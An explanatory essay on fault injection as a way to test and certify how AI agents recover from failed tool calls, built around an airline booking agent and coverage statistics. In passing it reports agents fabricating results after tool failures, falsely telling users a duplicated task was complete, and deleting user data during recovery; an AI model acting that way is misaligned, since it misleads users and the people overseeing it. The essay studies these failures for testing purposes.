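# Can fault injection certify how AI agents recover from failed tool calls?

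## What do fault injection, tool-call recovery and certification mean?

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a system to see how it responds. Engineers have used it for decades on computers that must keep working when a part breaks. They flip bits in memory or expose a chip to radiation, and record whether the machine still works correctly. Researchers now apply the method to AI agents, meaning language models that act on other software through tools such as a search engine, a database or a booking service. The researchers make a tool time out, return an error or return wrong data, and record what the agent does next.

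Engineers cause faults deliberately because waiting for them to happen takes too long. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk calculated that a stray bit flip has about a 1.3 in ten trillion chance of hitting a one-second program that uses one mebibyte of memory. Tool failures are far more common, but a company that wants to know how its agent copes with a particular failure halfway through a particular task may still wait a long time to collect a few hundred cases.

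### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the vocabulary that engineers of fault-tolerant systems use. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

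Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to move a booking from Monday to Tuesday. The airline's booking service has a bug that, under heavy load, makes it mark a change as confirmed before the database has saved it. The bug is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months. One busy afternoon the save does not go through, and the service lists the change as confirmed while the ticket is still for Monday. That wrong state is the error. When the service replies "change confirmed", the error has reached its output, and the service has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites or corrects them first.

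Avižienis and colleagues treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain of fault, error and failure starts again in that system. For the agent, the false confirmation is an external fault, and the false statement now in its record of the conversation is an error. If the agent then tells the traveller to come to the airport on Tuesday, the agent has failed too. An engineer at the booking service can therefore correctly call an event a failure while an engineer working on the agent correctly calls it a fault. A tool failure is wrong service at the tool's interface, and injecting one means injecting a fault into the agent.

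### How an agent calls a tool

The language model inside an agent only produces output for other software to act on. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. In the usual arrangement ordinary software around the model, the harness, does the running. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of the tools and the inputs each one accepts.
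2. The model proposes a call. It names a tool and gives the arguments, for instance a booking reference and a new date.
3. The harness sends the call to the tool.
4. The tool acts, or fails to.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model, which produces either another call or a final answer.

A model's context is the text it receives on each pass. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in that context. The harness therefore has much influence over recovery, because it can retry a call without leaving any trace in the context or withhold an error message. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting models to tools. Its documentation page *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which it never receives.

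A proposal to amend that standard, the Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. When the tool returned the rejection as a protocol error, the coding program Cursor would typically send the same request three times with a date in 2024, because nothing in the model's context explained the refusal. The standard's maintainers accepted the proposal, and such rejections now count as tool errors, which changed the model's chance of recovering without any change to the model itself.

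Testers can inject faults into this loop without changing the code of the agent or the tools. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) does this with a thin layer of software at the point where the agent calls each tool. The layer can refuse the call, delay the reply, withhold it permanently, or alter its contents.

### Four ways to fail to change a booking

The airline agent is the running example. Its tool is supposed to move the booking from Monday to Tuesday, and the traveller pays a fee for each change. The tool call can go wrong in four ways.

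| Case | What the tool does | What enters the context | Good recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Times out before acting | A timeout | Look up the booking, find it unchanged, and send the change again if a second charge is impossible |
| (b) | Makes the change, but the reply never arrives | A timeout | Look up the booking, find the Tuesday flight, and send nothing more |
| (c) | Returns an error | An error message | Retry, correct the request, or stop and tell the traveller, depending on the error |
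| (d) | Reports success without acting | A confirmation | Look up the booking anyway, find it unchanged, then repair it safely or tell the traveller |

Cases (a) and (b) are hard because the agent receives the same text in both. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) explains that retrying may duplicate the action, while assuming success may hide the fact that it never took place. The traveller could be charged a second fee or have no seat on Tuesday.

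A lookup often settles the matter, but not always. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, adds a third possible explanation for the timeout, that the request is still on its way. The agent looks up the booking, finds it still set for Monday, and sends the change again. Then the first request arrives too. Li proved that checking alone cannot solve this for a tool that treats every request as new. Any policy that eventually retries a lost request will also retry one that is late enough, and so duplicate it. Preventing this requires either a known limit on how long a request can be in transit or help from the tool itself. That help is usually an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service carry out a request at most once however many times it arrives.

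*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule. It accepts a retry only if a valid key protects it or there is authoritative proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A retry with neither counts as unsupported, even if it turns out well because the first attempt happened to fail. This seems right for a test meant to predict future behaviour, because the same kind of retry could charge the traveller twice next time.

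In case (c), the right action depends on the error message. Woo and colleagues sort errors by the action they call for. If the service is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If the message identifies a value to change, such as a date in the wrong format, the agent should correct it and call again. If the agent lacks permission to change this kind of ticket, it should stop and tell the traveller. A fourth group, which includes errors such as a missing file, has no single correct action. An error message also doesn't prove that the request had no effect. One of the faults Li injected is a general server error that the service returns after carrying out the request, so here too an agent that is about to incur a fee should first check whether the earlier request went through.

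Cases (a) to (c) are explicit failures, because a timeout or an error message shows that something is wrong. Case (d) is a silent failure, because it looks like success. Avižienis and colleagues call these "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures. They use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all, which an agent would usually see as a timeout and therefore as an explicit failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms.

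Recovery means reaching a correct outcome after a tool failure, or stopping safely and saying so, without leaving harmful side effects. A safe stop counts because, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) argues, someone further down the line can repair an honest failure but not a fabrication that nobody has noticed. For example, a traveller who is told "I could not change your booking" can phone the airline, while one who gets a false confirmation turns up on the wrong day. The paper still grades honest failures separately from correct answers, which is sensible because an agent that gave up at every timeout would be safe but close to useless.

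The condition about side effects is there because attempts at recovery can themselves do damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the agent's next steps did harm that remained at the end of the run. In two thirds of these 30 cases the agent duplicated something, and in the rest it deleted user data or made a new, incorrect change, such as ordering the wrong product. The user may not be told about the harm. In Li's experiments, agents that carried out an action twice told the user nine times out of ten that the task was complete.

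Avoiding duplicates is not enough either. Xu switched off the part of a test system that checks the outside service to find out what happened. The system created no duplicates after a crash, but it left all 100 interrupted actions unresolved. In the airline example, the traveller would have paid only once but still wouldn't know which day to fly.

### Two reasons to inject faults

In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) distinguish two purposes that one experiment can serve. The first is fault removal. Recovery mechanisms have their own design defects, which stay hidden until a fault triggers recovery, and injecting faults exposes them so that engineers can correct them. The second is fault forecasting, which estimates how often recovery works. Its main measure is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault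 correctly, given that the fault has occurred.

Fault removal does not need realistic faults. Schirmeier and colleagues call the representativeness of the injected faults "irrelevant" for revealing bugs. An engineer might make the booking tool lose its reply forty times in a row and find that the harness has charged the traveller forty fees. A real booking service may never behave like this, but one run is enough to show that the harness has no protection against duplicate charges. Realism matters only when the engineer has to decide which defect to fix first.

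Forecasting is different because its result is an average, which depends on the mix of faults. Suppose the airline agent recovers from 99% of explicit failures and 60% of silent ones. A test that injects equal numbers of each gives a recovery rate of 79.5%. The true rate is about 97% if only one tool failure in twenty is silent in real use, and about 68% if four in five are. The test's estimate is far off in both cases, even though every individual result was correct. Timing can also distort the estimate, since a lost reply may do more damage after payment than before it. When the aim is measurement, Schirmeier and colleagues therefore require a realistic distribution of faults over place and time, and test inputs that fairly represent real operation. Arlat and colleagues recommend statistically sampling both the faults and the system's activity from what engineers expect in operation.

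Finding defects and forecasting recovery can conflict. Choosing the harshest faults helps an engineer find defects, but it makes the average recovery rate a poor forecast. A forecast also covers only what happens once a fault has occurred, so to estimate how many travellers the agent will let down in a year, the airline must combine it with the rate at which its tools actually fail.

### The parts of a certificate

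A certificate is a claim, based on evidence such as test results, about how a system will behave. For the airline agent it might read: "When version 4.2 of the agent changes single-passenger bookings and its tools fail in the ways and proportions recorded last quarter, it fails to recover from at most 1 in 100 tool failures, with 95% confidence." Avižienis and colleagues already require most of this from a dependability specification, which must state how frequent and severe failures may be for specified classes of faults and a given use environment. The example has five parts.

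The first is the system version, which has to cover the model, its instructions, the harness and the wording of the tools' messages, because small changes in any of them can alter recovery. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with a valid idempotency key and a second, invalid one in view. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Fixing the version can also be difficult. The provider returned the model name they had requested but no identifier for the system behind it, so Liu and colleagues could not establish that the model had stayed the same throughout.

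The second part is the use, meaning which tasks the agent performs, for which users and with which tools. The third is the fault environment, meaning the kinds of tool failure the agent will meet, how often each occurs, and whether they occur singly or together. Engineers call these two parts together the operational profile. A certificate for changing bookings does not cover issuing refunds, and one that assumes isolated timeouts does not cover an outage of the whole reservation system.

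The bound is the highest rate of failed recovery that the certificate allows. In the example, this is a rate per tool failure; a bound per booking would be a different number. A second fee and a missed flight are not equally bad, so an airline might reasonably want a separate bound for each. The confidence level accounts for luck in the testing. At 95% confidence, the method would set the bound too low in at most one series of tests in twenty, provided that its assumptions hold.

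Fault injection can supply numbers for a claim of this form. Engineers run version 4.2 on a set of booking changes, break the tools in chosen ways, and count how often the agent recovers. But tool failures in deployment are rarer than in these tests, may occur together when they share a cause, and can take forms that nobody thought to inject. Can the test count support a bound, at a stated confidence, on how often the agent recovers in deployment? If it can't support the whole certificate, what narrower claim about the agent would it support?

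## How do engineers choose which faults to inject, where and when?

Before breaking the airline agent's tools, a tester has to decide what fault to inject, where and when. Each combination is one point in what engineers call the fault space. *ProFIPy* (Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a tool that injects bugs into Python programs, defines a fault model by the same three choices.

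### Why testers can only sample

Combining the choices of fault, location and time quickly produces more experiments than anyone can run. One mebibyte of memory holds about 8.4 million bits. If a program runs for one second on a processor that completes a billion cycles a second, any of those bits could flip during any of those cycles, which makes about 8.4 quadrillion possible experiments with a single type of fault. At a million experiments a second, running them all would take about 266 years.

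An agent offers fewer places to inject faults, but each run costs far more. Suppose that changing a booking takes 12 tool calls, and that the tester has eight kinds of tool failure, each lasting for one call, for three calls or until the end of the task. One task then has 12 × 8 × 3 = 288 single faults and about 41,000 pairs of faults. A thousand different tasks have 288,000 single faults and 41 million pairs, and each fault or pair needs several runs because an agent may act differently on each attempt. Even these counts are too low, because "returns wrong data" covers many different failures, and a wrong date alone could be any date.

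So every test is a sample, and the conclusions it supports depend on how the tester drew that sample. One option is to copy the mix of faults found in real use. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, describes how Christmansson and Chillarege did this with 408 faults that had surfaced in the field in IBM's MVS operating system. They chose error types at random, weighted by their frequency among the 408, and took into account how many faults each component had produced. They also based the workload on the conditions under which the faults had surfaced. The system had been running normally in 70% of cases, and an exception handler or recovery procedure was already active in another 18%. A test that injects only one fault per task leaves out cases like that 18%, in which a second fault occurs while the agent is still dealing with the first.

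But a new system has no such records, and the airline would also need records from the companies that run its tools.

Engineers need to choose when to inject a fault as carefully as they choose its type. Testers often inject an error at the first call to a function, or after a fixed delay. In an experiment on device drivers reported by Natella, Johansson and colleagues instead split the stream of calls into recurring sequences, such as setting up a connection or reading data, and injected errors within each sequence. Some weaknesses appeared only during particular sequences. A similar test of the airline agent would drop a reply before the payment in some runs and after it in others.

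### From bit flips to realistic bugs

The oldest fault models imitate physical damage. A bit flip briefly inverts one bit and represents disturbances such as electromagnetic interference. A "stuck-at" fault holds a bit at 0 or 1 permanently and represents a manufacturing defect. Engineers can produce these faults on real hardware, as the Delta-4 engineers did by forcing signals on chip pins, or they can use software to overwrite memory and processor registers, which is much cheaper. The models work well because many physical causes produce the same small change.

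Bugs in software have no such common form. Natella describes an attempt to use a tool built for hardware faults to reproduce known bugs in programs written for a programming contest. The tool could imitate a wrong comparison and many wrong assignments by changing a few machine instructions, but it could not imitate mistakes in an algorithm. In one example, the programmer had forgotten to call a function that returns the larger of two numbers, which changed the machine code for several statements.

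Researchers therefore turned to code mutation, which means changing a program slightly to introduce a plausible bug. The best-known method is G-SWFIT, the Generic Software Fault Injection Technique, which João Durães and Henrique Madeira developed from a field study of real bugs. They examined hundreds of bug fixes in open-source programs, looking for relatively common mistakes that appeared in every project. According to Cotroneo and colleagues, this produced 13 fault types that cover 60% of the bugs in the sample. Ten of the 13 are omissions, such as a missing function call, a missing "if" or an uninitialised variable.

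G-SWFIT works on compiled programs, so the tester doesn't need the source code. For each fault type, it has a pattern to search for in the machine code, a change to make wherever the pattern occurs, and rules that exclude unrealistic places. To imitate a forgotten function call, it deletes a call instruction, unless the program uses the call's result or the call is the only statement in its block. To imitate a forgotten "if", it removes only constructs that contain at most five statements, since a programmer is unlikely to forget a longer one. The booking service's bug, which marks a change as confirmed before the database has saved it, would fit this family well because one missing check could cause it.

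Injected bugs need realistic locations as well as realistic types. Natella, Winter and colleagues point out in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that, in many locations, ordinary test suites easily find the bugs that mutation creates. Such bugs would rarely survive until release, so a system's recovery from them is weak evidence of how it would handle the bugs that do. The researchers therefore mutate only functions that resemble fault-prone code in size and in the number of other functions they call.

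The 60% figure also means that 40% of the bugs in the original sample fit none of the 13 types. Cotroneo and colleagues object to fixed lists for this reason, among others, and argue that users of modern cloud systems also need to inject performance bottlenecks, failed updates and incompatibilities between components. Their tool lets a tester specify a code pattern to find and the faulty code to replace it with. One of their examples removes calls whose names begin with "delete" from OpenStack, a large cloud platform, because its developers had forgotten such calls before. An airline could do the same with last month's incident. This is a sensible way to prevent a known failure from recurring, but a list of memorable incidents doesn't show how often each kind occurs.

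### Error codes at the library boundary

Most programs reach the disk, the network and memory through libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When something goes wrong underneath, the program usually learns of it from an error code that a library function returns. Marinescu, Banabic and Candea, in *An Extensible Technique for High-Precision Testing of Recovery Code*, describe a tool called LFI that injects faults at this boundary. They consider injecting every possible error infeasible and think that random injection is unlikely to find bugs in a reasonable time, so much of the tool is about choosing well. It works in three steps:

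1. LFI analyses the library's compiled code to work out which values each function can return when it fails.
2. It searches the program for places that call those functions without checking for those values, since these are likely bugs.
3. It puts a substitute library between the program and the real one. The substitute normally passes each call on, but when a condition called a trigger holds, it returns the error instead.

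The rule that triggers a fault can be as simple as "the fifth call to this function" or "one call in ten at random". It can also depend on which part of the program made the call, or on the value of a variable. Marinescu and colleagues compared triggers on a bug that crashes the MySQL database if closing a file fails at a certain point. Making 10% of file closings fail at random exposed the bug in 16 of 100 runs. Restricting the random failures to calls from the source file that contained the bug raised this to 45. When the trigger made a closing fail only when the program had just released a lock, the bug appeared in all 100. The researchers already knew where the bug was, so the experiment measures how reliably a trigger can reproduce a bug, not how quickly it would find a new one.

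Without source code or help from developers, LFI exposed 11 serious, previously unreported bugs in MySQL, the BIND name server, the version-control system Git and a research system for replicated data. One of the Git bugs caused data loss. Two of the bugs, in BIND and MySQL, were in the recovery code itself. BIND correctly detected that it had failed to obtain memory and started to clean up, but the clean-up code depended on an earlier step that had not finished, and BIND crashed. Programmers rarely see recovery code run. With LFI injecting errors, the existing tests for Git and BIND executed about 35% and 60% more of the recovery code respectively, although their coverage of each whole program rose by less than one percentage point.

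Marinescu and colleagues also warn against impossible faults, which waste the time of whoever investigates them. For example, some error codes can occur only on a connection that the program has set not to wait for data. The same applies to tools. If the booking service never returns a "file not found" error, a failure to handle one is hardly worth fixing.

### Working backwards from a success

In lineage-driven fault injection, the tester starts from a successful run, traces which messages and stored records the correct outcome depended on, and chooses injection points from among them. The tester can leave out faults that affect none of this data, because those faults couldn't have changed the outcome by themselves.

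Suppose a run ends with the traveller booked into a seat on Tuesday. The seat depends on the record in the airline's database, which depends on the change request, which depends on the lookup that supplied the booking reference. Losing the change request would break this chain, so the tester injects that loss. If the traveller still gets the seat because the harness sent the request again, the retry is a second route to the same outcome. The tester adds it to the recorded dependencies and next injects a combination of faults that cuts both routes, such as losing both the request and the retry. This continues until a combination produces a wrong outcome, or until no combinations are left to try within the tester's limit on the number of faults.

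This can shrink the 41,000 pairs from the earlier example to a handful that matter, and it can find combinations that random sampling would seldom hit. It doesn't estimate how often a combination that defeats the agent will occur, which could be daily or never, so it is much better for removing faults than for forecasting failures. Applying it to an agent also raises a problem that ordinary software doesn't have. The harness can record which tool results entered the model's context, but it can't directly record which ones the model relied on when it chose its next call.

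### The fault-free run and dormant faults

To see what a fault did, engineers also run the same workload with no fault injected. They call this the reference run or "golden run". Any difference between the two runs should be an effect of the fault.

This works only if nothing else varies. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, gave each program the same input files every time and forced its random number generator to produce the same sequence. They used programs that do one thing at a time, and replaced memory addresses, which can change from run to run, with labels that don't. They then confirmed that the runs without faults matched exactly. It is harder to make a language model behave the same way every time. An agent may look up the fare before the booking in one run and after it in the next with no fault in either, so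 a difference from a single reference run proves little. Running each task several times without faults at least shows how much the agent varies and how often it raises false alarms, as Kraishan's agents did.

Often the faulty run is the same as the reference run. A fault that has not yet caused an error is called dormant. The program may never execute the faulty line, or may execute it only with inputs for which the bug makes no difference. Testers often use the word more loosely for any injected fault with no visible effect, including one whose error stays inside the component until something overwrites it. Lanzaro and colleagues injected 2,957 bugs into three widely used libraries, only in code that their workload executed, and 61.8% of the bugs neither changed the program's output nor corrupted any data visible to the calling program.

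Dormant faults waste time and can distort the recovery rate. For example, a tester might schedule a timeout for the agent's third call to the booking tool in 100 runs, but the agent makes only two calls in 40 of them. The timeout occurs in the other 60 runs, and the agent recovers in 45, so its recovery rate is 75%. Counting every run that ended well would give 85%, because that count includes the 40 runs that contained no fault.

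A less clear case is when the tool returns a wrong fare that the agent never uses. The fault reached the agent, but the agent had to do nothing to recover. It seems best to report the rate both with and without such runs, since neither is obviously right.

### Can an error at the interface stand for a bug behind it?

A mutation puts a bug inside a component, which then affects what the caller receives, whereas LFI directly changes what the caller receives and leaves the component alone. Testers of the airline agent will usually have to use LFI's approach, because the booking service belongs to another team or company and they can't change its code. How accurately they can predict the agent's recovery then depends on how closely the injected errors resemble those caused by real bugs in the service.

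Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006), in *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, compared two kinds of fault injection on applications written in Java and C. In one set of experiments they corrupted the parameters passed through a component's interface. In the other they changed the component's code to imitate typical programming errors taken from a large field study. The two kinds affected the systems differently. Natella concludes from this comparison that they complement each other and neither can replace the other.

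Comparing the effects on the whole system shows that the two methods differ, but not what is wrong with the injected errors. Lanzaro and colleagues looked at the interface itself. In each of 2,957 experiments, they recorded every value the library returned and everything it wrote to memory that the calling program could reach. They compared this record with the one from the reference run only up to the first call that differed, because later differences might have come from the calling program's reaction rather than from the bug.

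When the bugs corrupted data, they corrupted far more than a bit flip would, with a median of between 50 and 110 bytes depending on the library. Across the three libraries, 688 runs ended in a crash, a hang or wrong output, but the library returned a wrong value in only 238 of them. A program that checked only return values would have had no warning in about two thirds of the failing runs.

Even when the return value was wrong, it usually did not look like the errors that LFI injects. Only 76 of the 238 wrong values were −1 or a null pointer, which C programs conventionally use to signal failure. Most of the others looked like ordinary values. In 179 of the 238 cases (75.2%), the library had also corrupted memory during the same call. This proportion was 100% for the compression library and the database, but only 55% for the XML library.

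The 75.2% probably overstates how often an error code comes with real damage. Lanzaro and colleagues counted memory as corrupted if the library failed to write something it had written in the reference run. A function that detects a problem and returns early will skip some writes, and a caller that acts on the error code would never read the missing data.

Natella and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They injected 10,287 bugs into components of ten C and C++ programs from a standard benchmark, with tasks such as compressing files, finding paths on a map and processing XML. They used 12 fault types from the field studies, in roughly the same proportions as in released software. After every call to the component, they compared all the data the main program could reach with the same data in the reference run.

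Interface errors, meaning corrupted data that the main program could see, occurred in 31.8% of all experiments, ranging from 12.8% for a program that plays Go to 71.5% for the path-finding program. Leaving out dormant faults raises the overall share to 55.6%, which implies that about 43% of the injected faults were dormant. Some mutations don't change a program's behaviour and so aren't bugs. Natella and colleagues give both numbers because they couldn't tell how many of the dormant mutations were of this kind. The right figure is 31.8% if none were and 55.6% if all were.

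They then checked whether the component signalled trouble. A signal could be a return value that indicates failure, a deliberate halt, or a crash that the operating system reports. Unlike the two percentages above, those below are shares of the experiments that produced corrupted data, a signal or both. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for the airline's booking tool.

| What reached the main program | Share | Equivalent at the booking tool |
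|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data and no signal | 45.8% | "Change confirmed", but the ticket is still for Monday |
| A signal and no corrupted data | 38.2% | An error message, and the booking is unchanged |
| Corrupted data and a signal | 16.0% | An error message, but the tool has charged the fee |

The study's introduction presents the 45.8% and the 16.0% as shares of the experiments in general, which makes them look larger than they are. Silent corruption occurred in roughly 24% of all 10,287 experiments. However, about three quarters of the experiments that corrupted data gave no signal. The 16.0% needs the same caution as Lanzaro's 75.2%, because data also differs from the reference run when a component stopped before filling it in.

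Engineers who have to invent wrong tool results can draw on the content of the corrupted data. Bit flips were rare. Corrupted whole numbers were mostly special values such as 0, or were close to the correct number. Wrong pointers tended to lead to valid data unrelated to the request, and damaged lists usually had either missing or wrong entries, but not both. For the booking tool, this suggests a fare that is slightly off, another traveller's valid booking, or a list of flights that stops too soon, all of which are harder to notice than random characters.

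In most programs, a bug corrupted new data in only one or a few calls, but it could do so hundreds of times in programs that called the component in a long loop. When a component both corrupted data and signalled an error, the signal came in the same call as the corruption in 65.3% of cases. In 13.6% it came more than ten calls later, and by then an agent might already have told the traveller that everything was fine.

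### What a test with only error codes leaves out

Interface injection is still useful despite these objections. It takes little effort, needs no source code and wastes few experiments, because every injection produces an error at the interface, whereas many mutations stay dormant. Marinescu and colleagues found 11 real bugs this way, even though the injected errors may have been unrepresentative. Error codes are also well suited to imitating overload, a lost connection or a full disk, which the studies of mutated code did not cover.

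The evidence also counts more against injecting a narrow range of errors than against injecting errors at the interface. A tester can return wrong data at an interface as easily as an error code, and Iannillo's tool already allows this. Natella and colleagues themselves recommend injecting at the interface, provided that the tests include silent corruption, signals, and combinations of the two.

A test that injects only error codes is much more limited. In the experiments of Natella and colleagues, it would have reproduced at most the 38.2% of cases in which a signal came with intact data, and fewer if crashes don't count as error codes. For the airline agent, it would cover clean refusals but miss the false confirmation and the error message that follows a successful charge. Adding the silent cases would most likely lower the recovery rate, since Kraishan's agents noticed them much less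 often than explicit errors.

The right proportion of silent failures for an airline's test can't be taken from the studies of C and C++. The components in those studies share memory with the program that calls them, so one bug can damage thousands of bytes of the caller's data. A booking service instead sends back a short message over a network. If its code crashes, the web server in front of it will often return a standard error, which would make explicit failures more common than they were in these experiments. But silent failures can also occur without shared memory. Natella and colleagues cite an analysis by Tan and colleagues of more than 2,000 bugs in Linux, Mozilla's software and the Apache web server. The largest group was mistakes in what the program was meant to do, such as a forgotten special case, and most of these produced wrong behaviour without a crash. A booking service written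 in any language can easily contain such mistakes. The airline would have to measure the proportion of silent failures on its own tools.

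## How do injected faults become an estimate of reliability?

After the experiments, the tester has a list of which runs the agent recovered in and which it didn't. Arlat and colleagues describe how to turn this list into a forecast of reliability. Engineers first estimate coverage, the share of faults that the system handles correctly, and then combine it with how often faults occur in real use.

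### Faults, workload, readouts and measures

Arlat and colleagues describe a series of fault-injection experiments with four sets:

- F contains the faults to inject. For the airline agent, one of them might be a lost reply to the third call to the booking tool.
- A, for "activation", contains the workloads that the system performs while the testers inject faults, such as particular booking changes.
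- R contains the readouts, meaning what the testers record in each run. For the agent, these would include its tool calls, its final message and the state of the airline's database afterwards.
- M contains the measures that the testers calculate from the other three sets, such as coverage and the average time to recover.

The readouts must show whether the fault became an error, whether the system detected the error, and whether it tolerated the error. Arlat and colleagues draw these possibilities as a graph, in which a run takes one of five paths from the injected fault to the outcome.

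| Path | Example with the airline agent | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault never becomes an error | The agent finishes before the call that was due to fail | Leave it out |
| The system detects and tolerates the error | The agent sees a timeout, looks up the booking and repairs it | Recovered |
| The system detects the error but doesn't tolerate it | The agent sees a timeout, retries and charges a second fee | Not recovered |
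| The system neither detects nor tolerates the error | The agent passes on a false confirmation | Not recovered |
| The system doesn't detect the error, but the outcome looks correct | The agent never questions a wrong fare, and the final price is right | Uncertain |

The estimate of coverage is C = N/n, where n is the number of runs in which the injected fault became an error, and N is the number of those runs in which the system tolerated it.

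The last path in the table is awkward because testers can't always tell from the readouts why the outcome was correct. An unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or the error may still be in the system and cause a failure later. Suppose the fault became an error in 1,000 runs. The agent noticed and repaired the problem in 880 of them, ended correctly without any sign of noticing in 60, and failed in the other 60. Coverage is 94% if the 60 unexplained successes are genuine and 88% if they would all have failed later. Arlat and colleagues mention using the lower figure as the more conservative option.

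Coverage also depends on how long the testers wait. Arlat and colleagues define C(t) as the probability that the system has recovered within a time t of the fault. This probability rises with t and usually levels off below 100%, because the system never handles some faults. A real test has to stop at some point, and a system that hasn't recovered by then might still do so later. Counting all such runs as failures makes the coverage estimate pessimistic. The average recovery time is optimistic, because it leaves out any recovery that would have finished after the cut-off.

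The coverage estimate is pessimistic only if a recovery lasts after the tester observes it. An agent's recovery may not last if a delayed request is still on its way. When the tester looks, the database can show one fee and a seat on Tuesday, but a minute later it can show a second fee. Stopping the test before that request takes effect would make the agent look better than it is. The tester should check the database again once no earlier request can still take effect, even if the agent gave its final answer long before.

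### Sampling from real use

C = N/n estimates coverage in real use only if each experiment is a random draw from the combinations of fault and workload that occur there. The test must match how often each fault occurs with each kind of task, as well as the overall mix of faults and of tasks. If the booking tool mostly times out during storms, when stranded travellers ask for complicated changes, a test that pairs timeouts with tasks at random will include too many timeouts on easy tasks.

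Changing the workload alone can alter the result considerably. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected bit flips into a processor designed for spacecraft while it sorted seven numbers. They injected 4,000 faults for each of 25 starting orders. The share of faults that led to an undetected wrong result ranged from 7.80% for one order to 13.67% when the numbers started in reverse order. The margin of error on each figure was only about one percentage point because it accounted for random variation in which faults were chosen, but not for the choice of starting order.

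### Weighting classes of faults

Simple random sampling gives little information about rare faults. If one tool failure in twenty is a false confirmation, 800 randomly chosen experiments will include only about 40 of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the faults into classes, called strata, and testing each class separately. The overall coverage is then a weighted sum:

C = Σ wᵢCᵢ

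Cᵢ is the coverage for class i, and wᵢ is that class's share of the faults in real use. The workload can define the classes too.

Suppose the airline runs 200 experiments for each kind of tool failure and knows from its records how common each kind is.

| Tool failure | Share in real use | Runs with recovery | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout before acting | 50% | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Change made, reply lost | 10% | 150 of 200 | 75% |
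| Error message | 35% | 196 of 200 | 98% |
| False confirmation | 5% | 110 of 200 | 55% |

The weighted sum is about 92%. Adding up all the runs would give 646 out of 800, or about 81%, which is too low because the test deliberately included so many difficult cases. The airline can also update its estimate without new experiments. If false confirmations rise to 15% of tool failures and timeouts fall to 40%, coverage drops to about 88%, provided the agent handles each kind of failure as well as before.

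Weights can matter even more than this. Schirmeier and colleagues describe a common shortcut for testing bit flips in memory. A flip has the same effect at any moment between the time a program writes a value and the time it next reads it, so testers run one experiment to represent the whole interval. They should weight its result by the interval's length. For a small test program called SYNC2, the shortcut reduced about 150 million possible experiments to 19,553. Counting each result once gave a coverage of 53.83%, but weighting the results correctly gave 87.07%.

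When tasks define the classes, each class should be weighted by its share of the faults, not its share of the tasks. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 bookings are simple and 100 are complicated. The tools fail 9 times during the simple bookings and 10 times during the complicated ones, and the agent recovers from 95% and 60% of these failures respectively. Weighting by bookings gives a coverage of 91.5%, but the correct figure is about 77%, because more than half of the tool failures occur in the complicated bookings. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) derives the general form of this error. Weighting by tasks overstates coverage when faults are more common in the cases that the system handles badly and understates it when they are less common there, so the result isn't a safe lower limit.

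Confidence limits for a weighted sum are harder to calculate than for a single proportion. Early methods used a normal approximation, which works badly when failures are very rare. For example, if the agent recovers in all 200 runs of a class, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) develops limits that don't need this approximation. Of the three methods it considers, only one was computationally practical, and it was often more conservative than the others.

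Bayesian methods instead start from a prior probability distribution for the coverage and update it with the results. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) reports that one such method gave much less conservative limits for two hypothetical systems, though they were still more conservative than those from simple random sampling. Stratified testing may therefore reveal more about rare failures but support only a weaker claim about the overall rate.

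The weighted sum also needs accurate weights, and injecting more faults cannot provide them. Folkesson and Karlsson use the same formula for different inputs and leave estimating the weights as a separate problem.

### From coverage to reliability

How often a system fails also depends on the fault rate. An agent that recovers from 95% of tool failures leaves 5 unrecovered failures per 10,000 bookings if its tools fail once in every 100 bookings. If they fail once in every 10, it leaves 50. As a rough rule:

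rate of unrecovered failures ≈ rate of faults × (1 − C)

Arlat and colleagues use a fuller version that accounts for time. In their model, a system is still working at a given time if no fault has occurred by then, or if it handled the first one. They ignore the risk of running out of spare components after several faults, because in the systems they consider, this is much less likely than mishandling the first fault.

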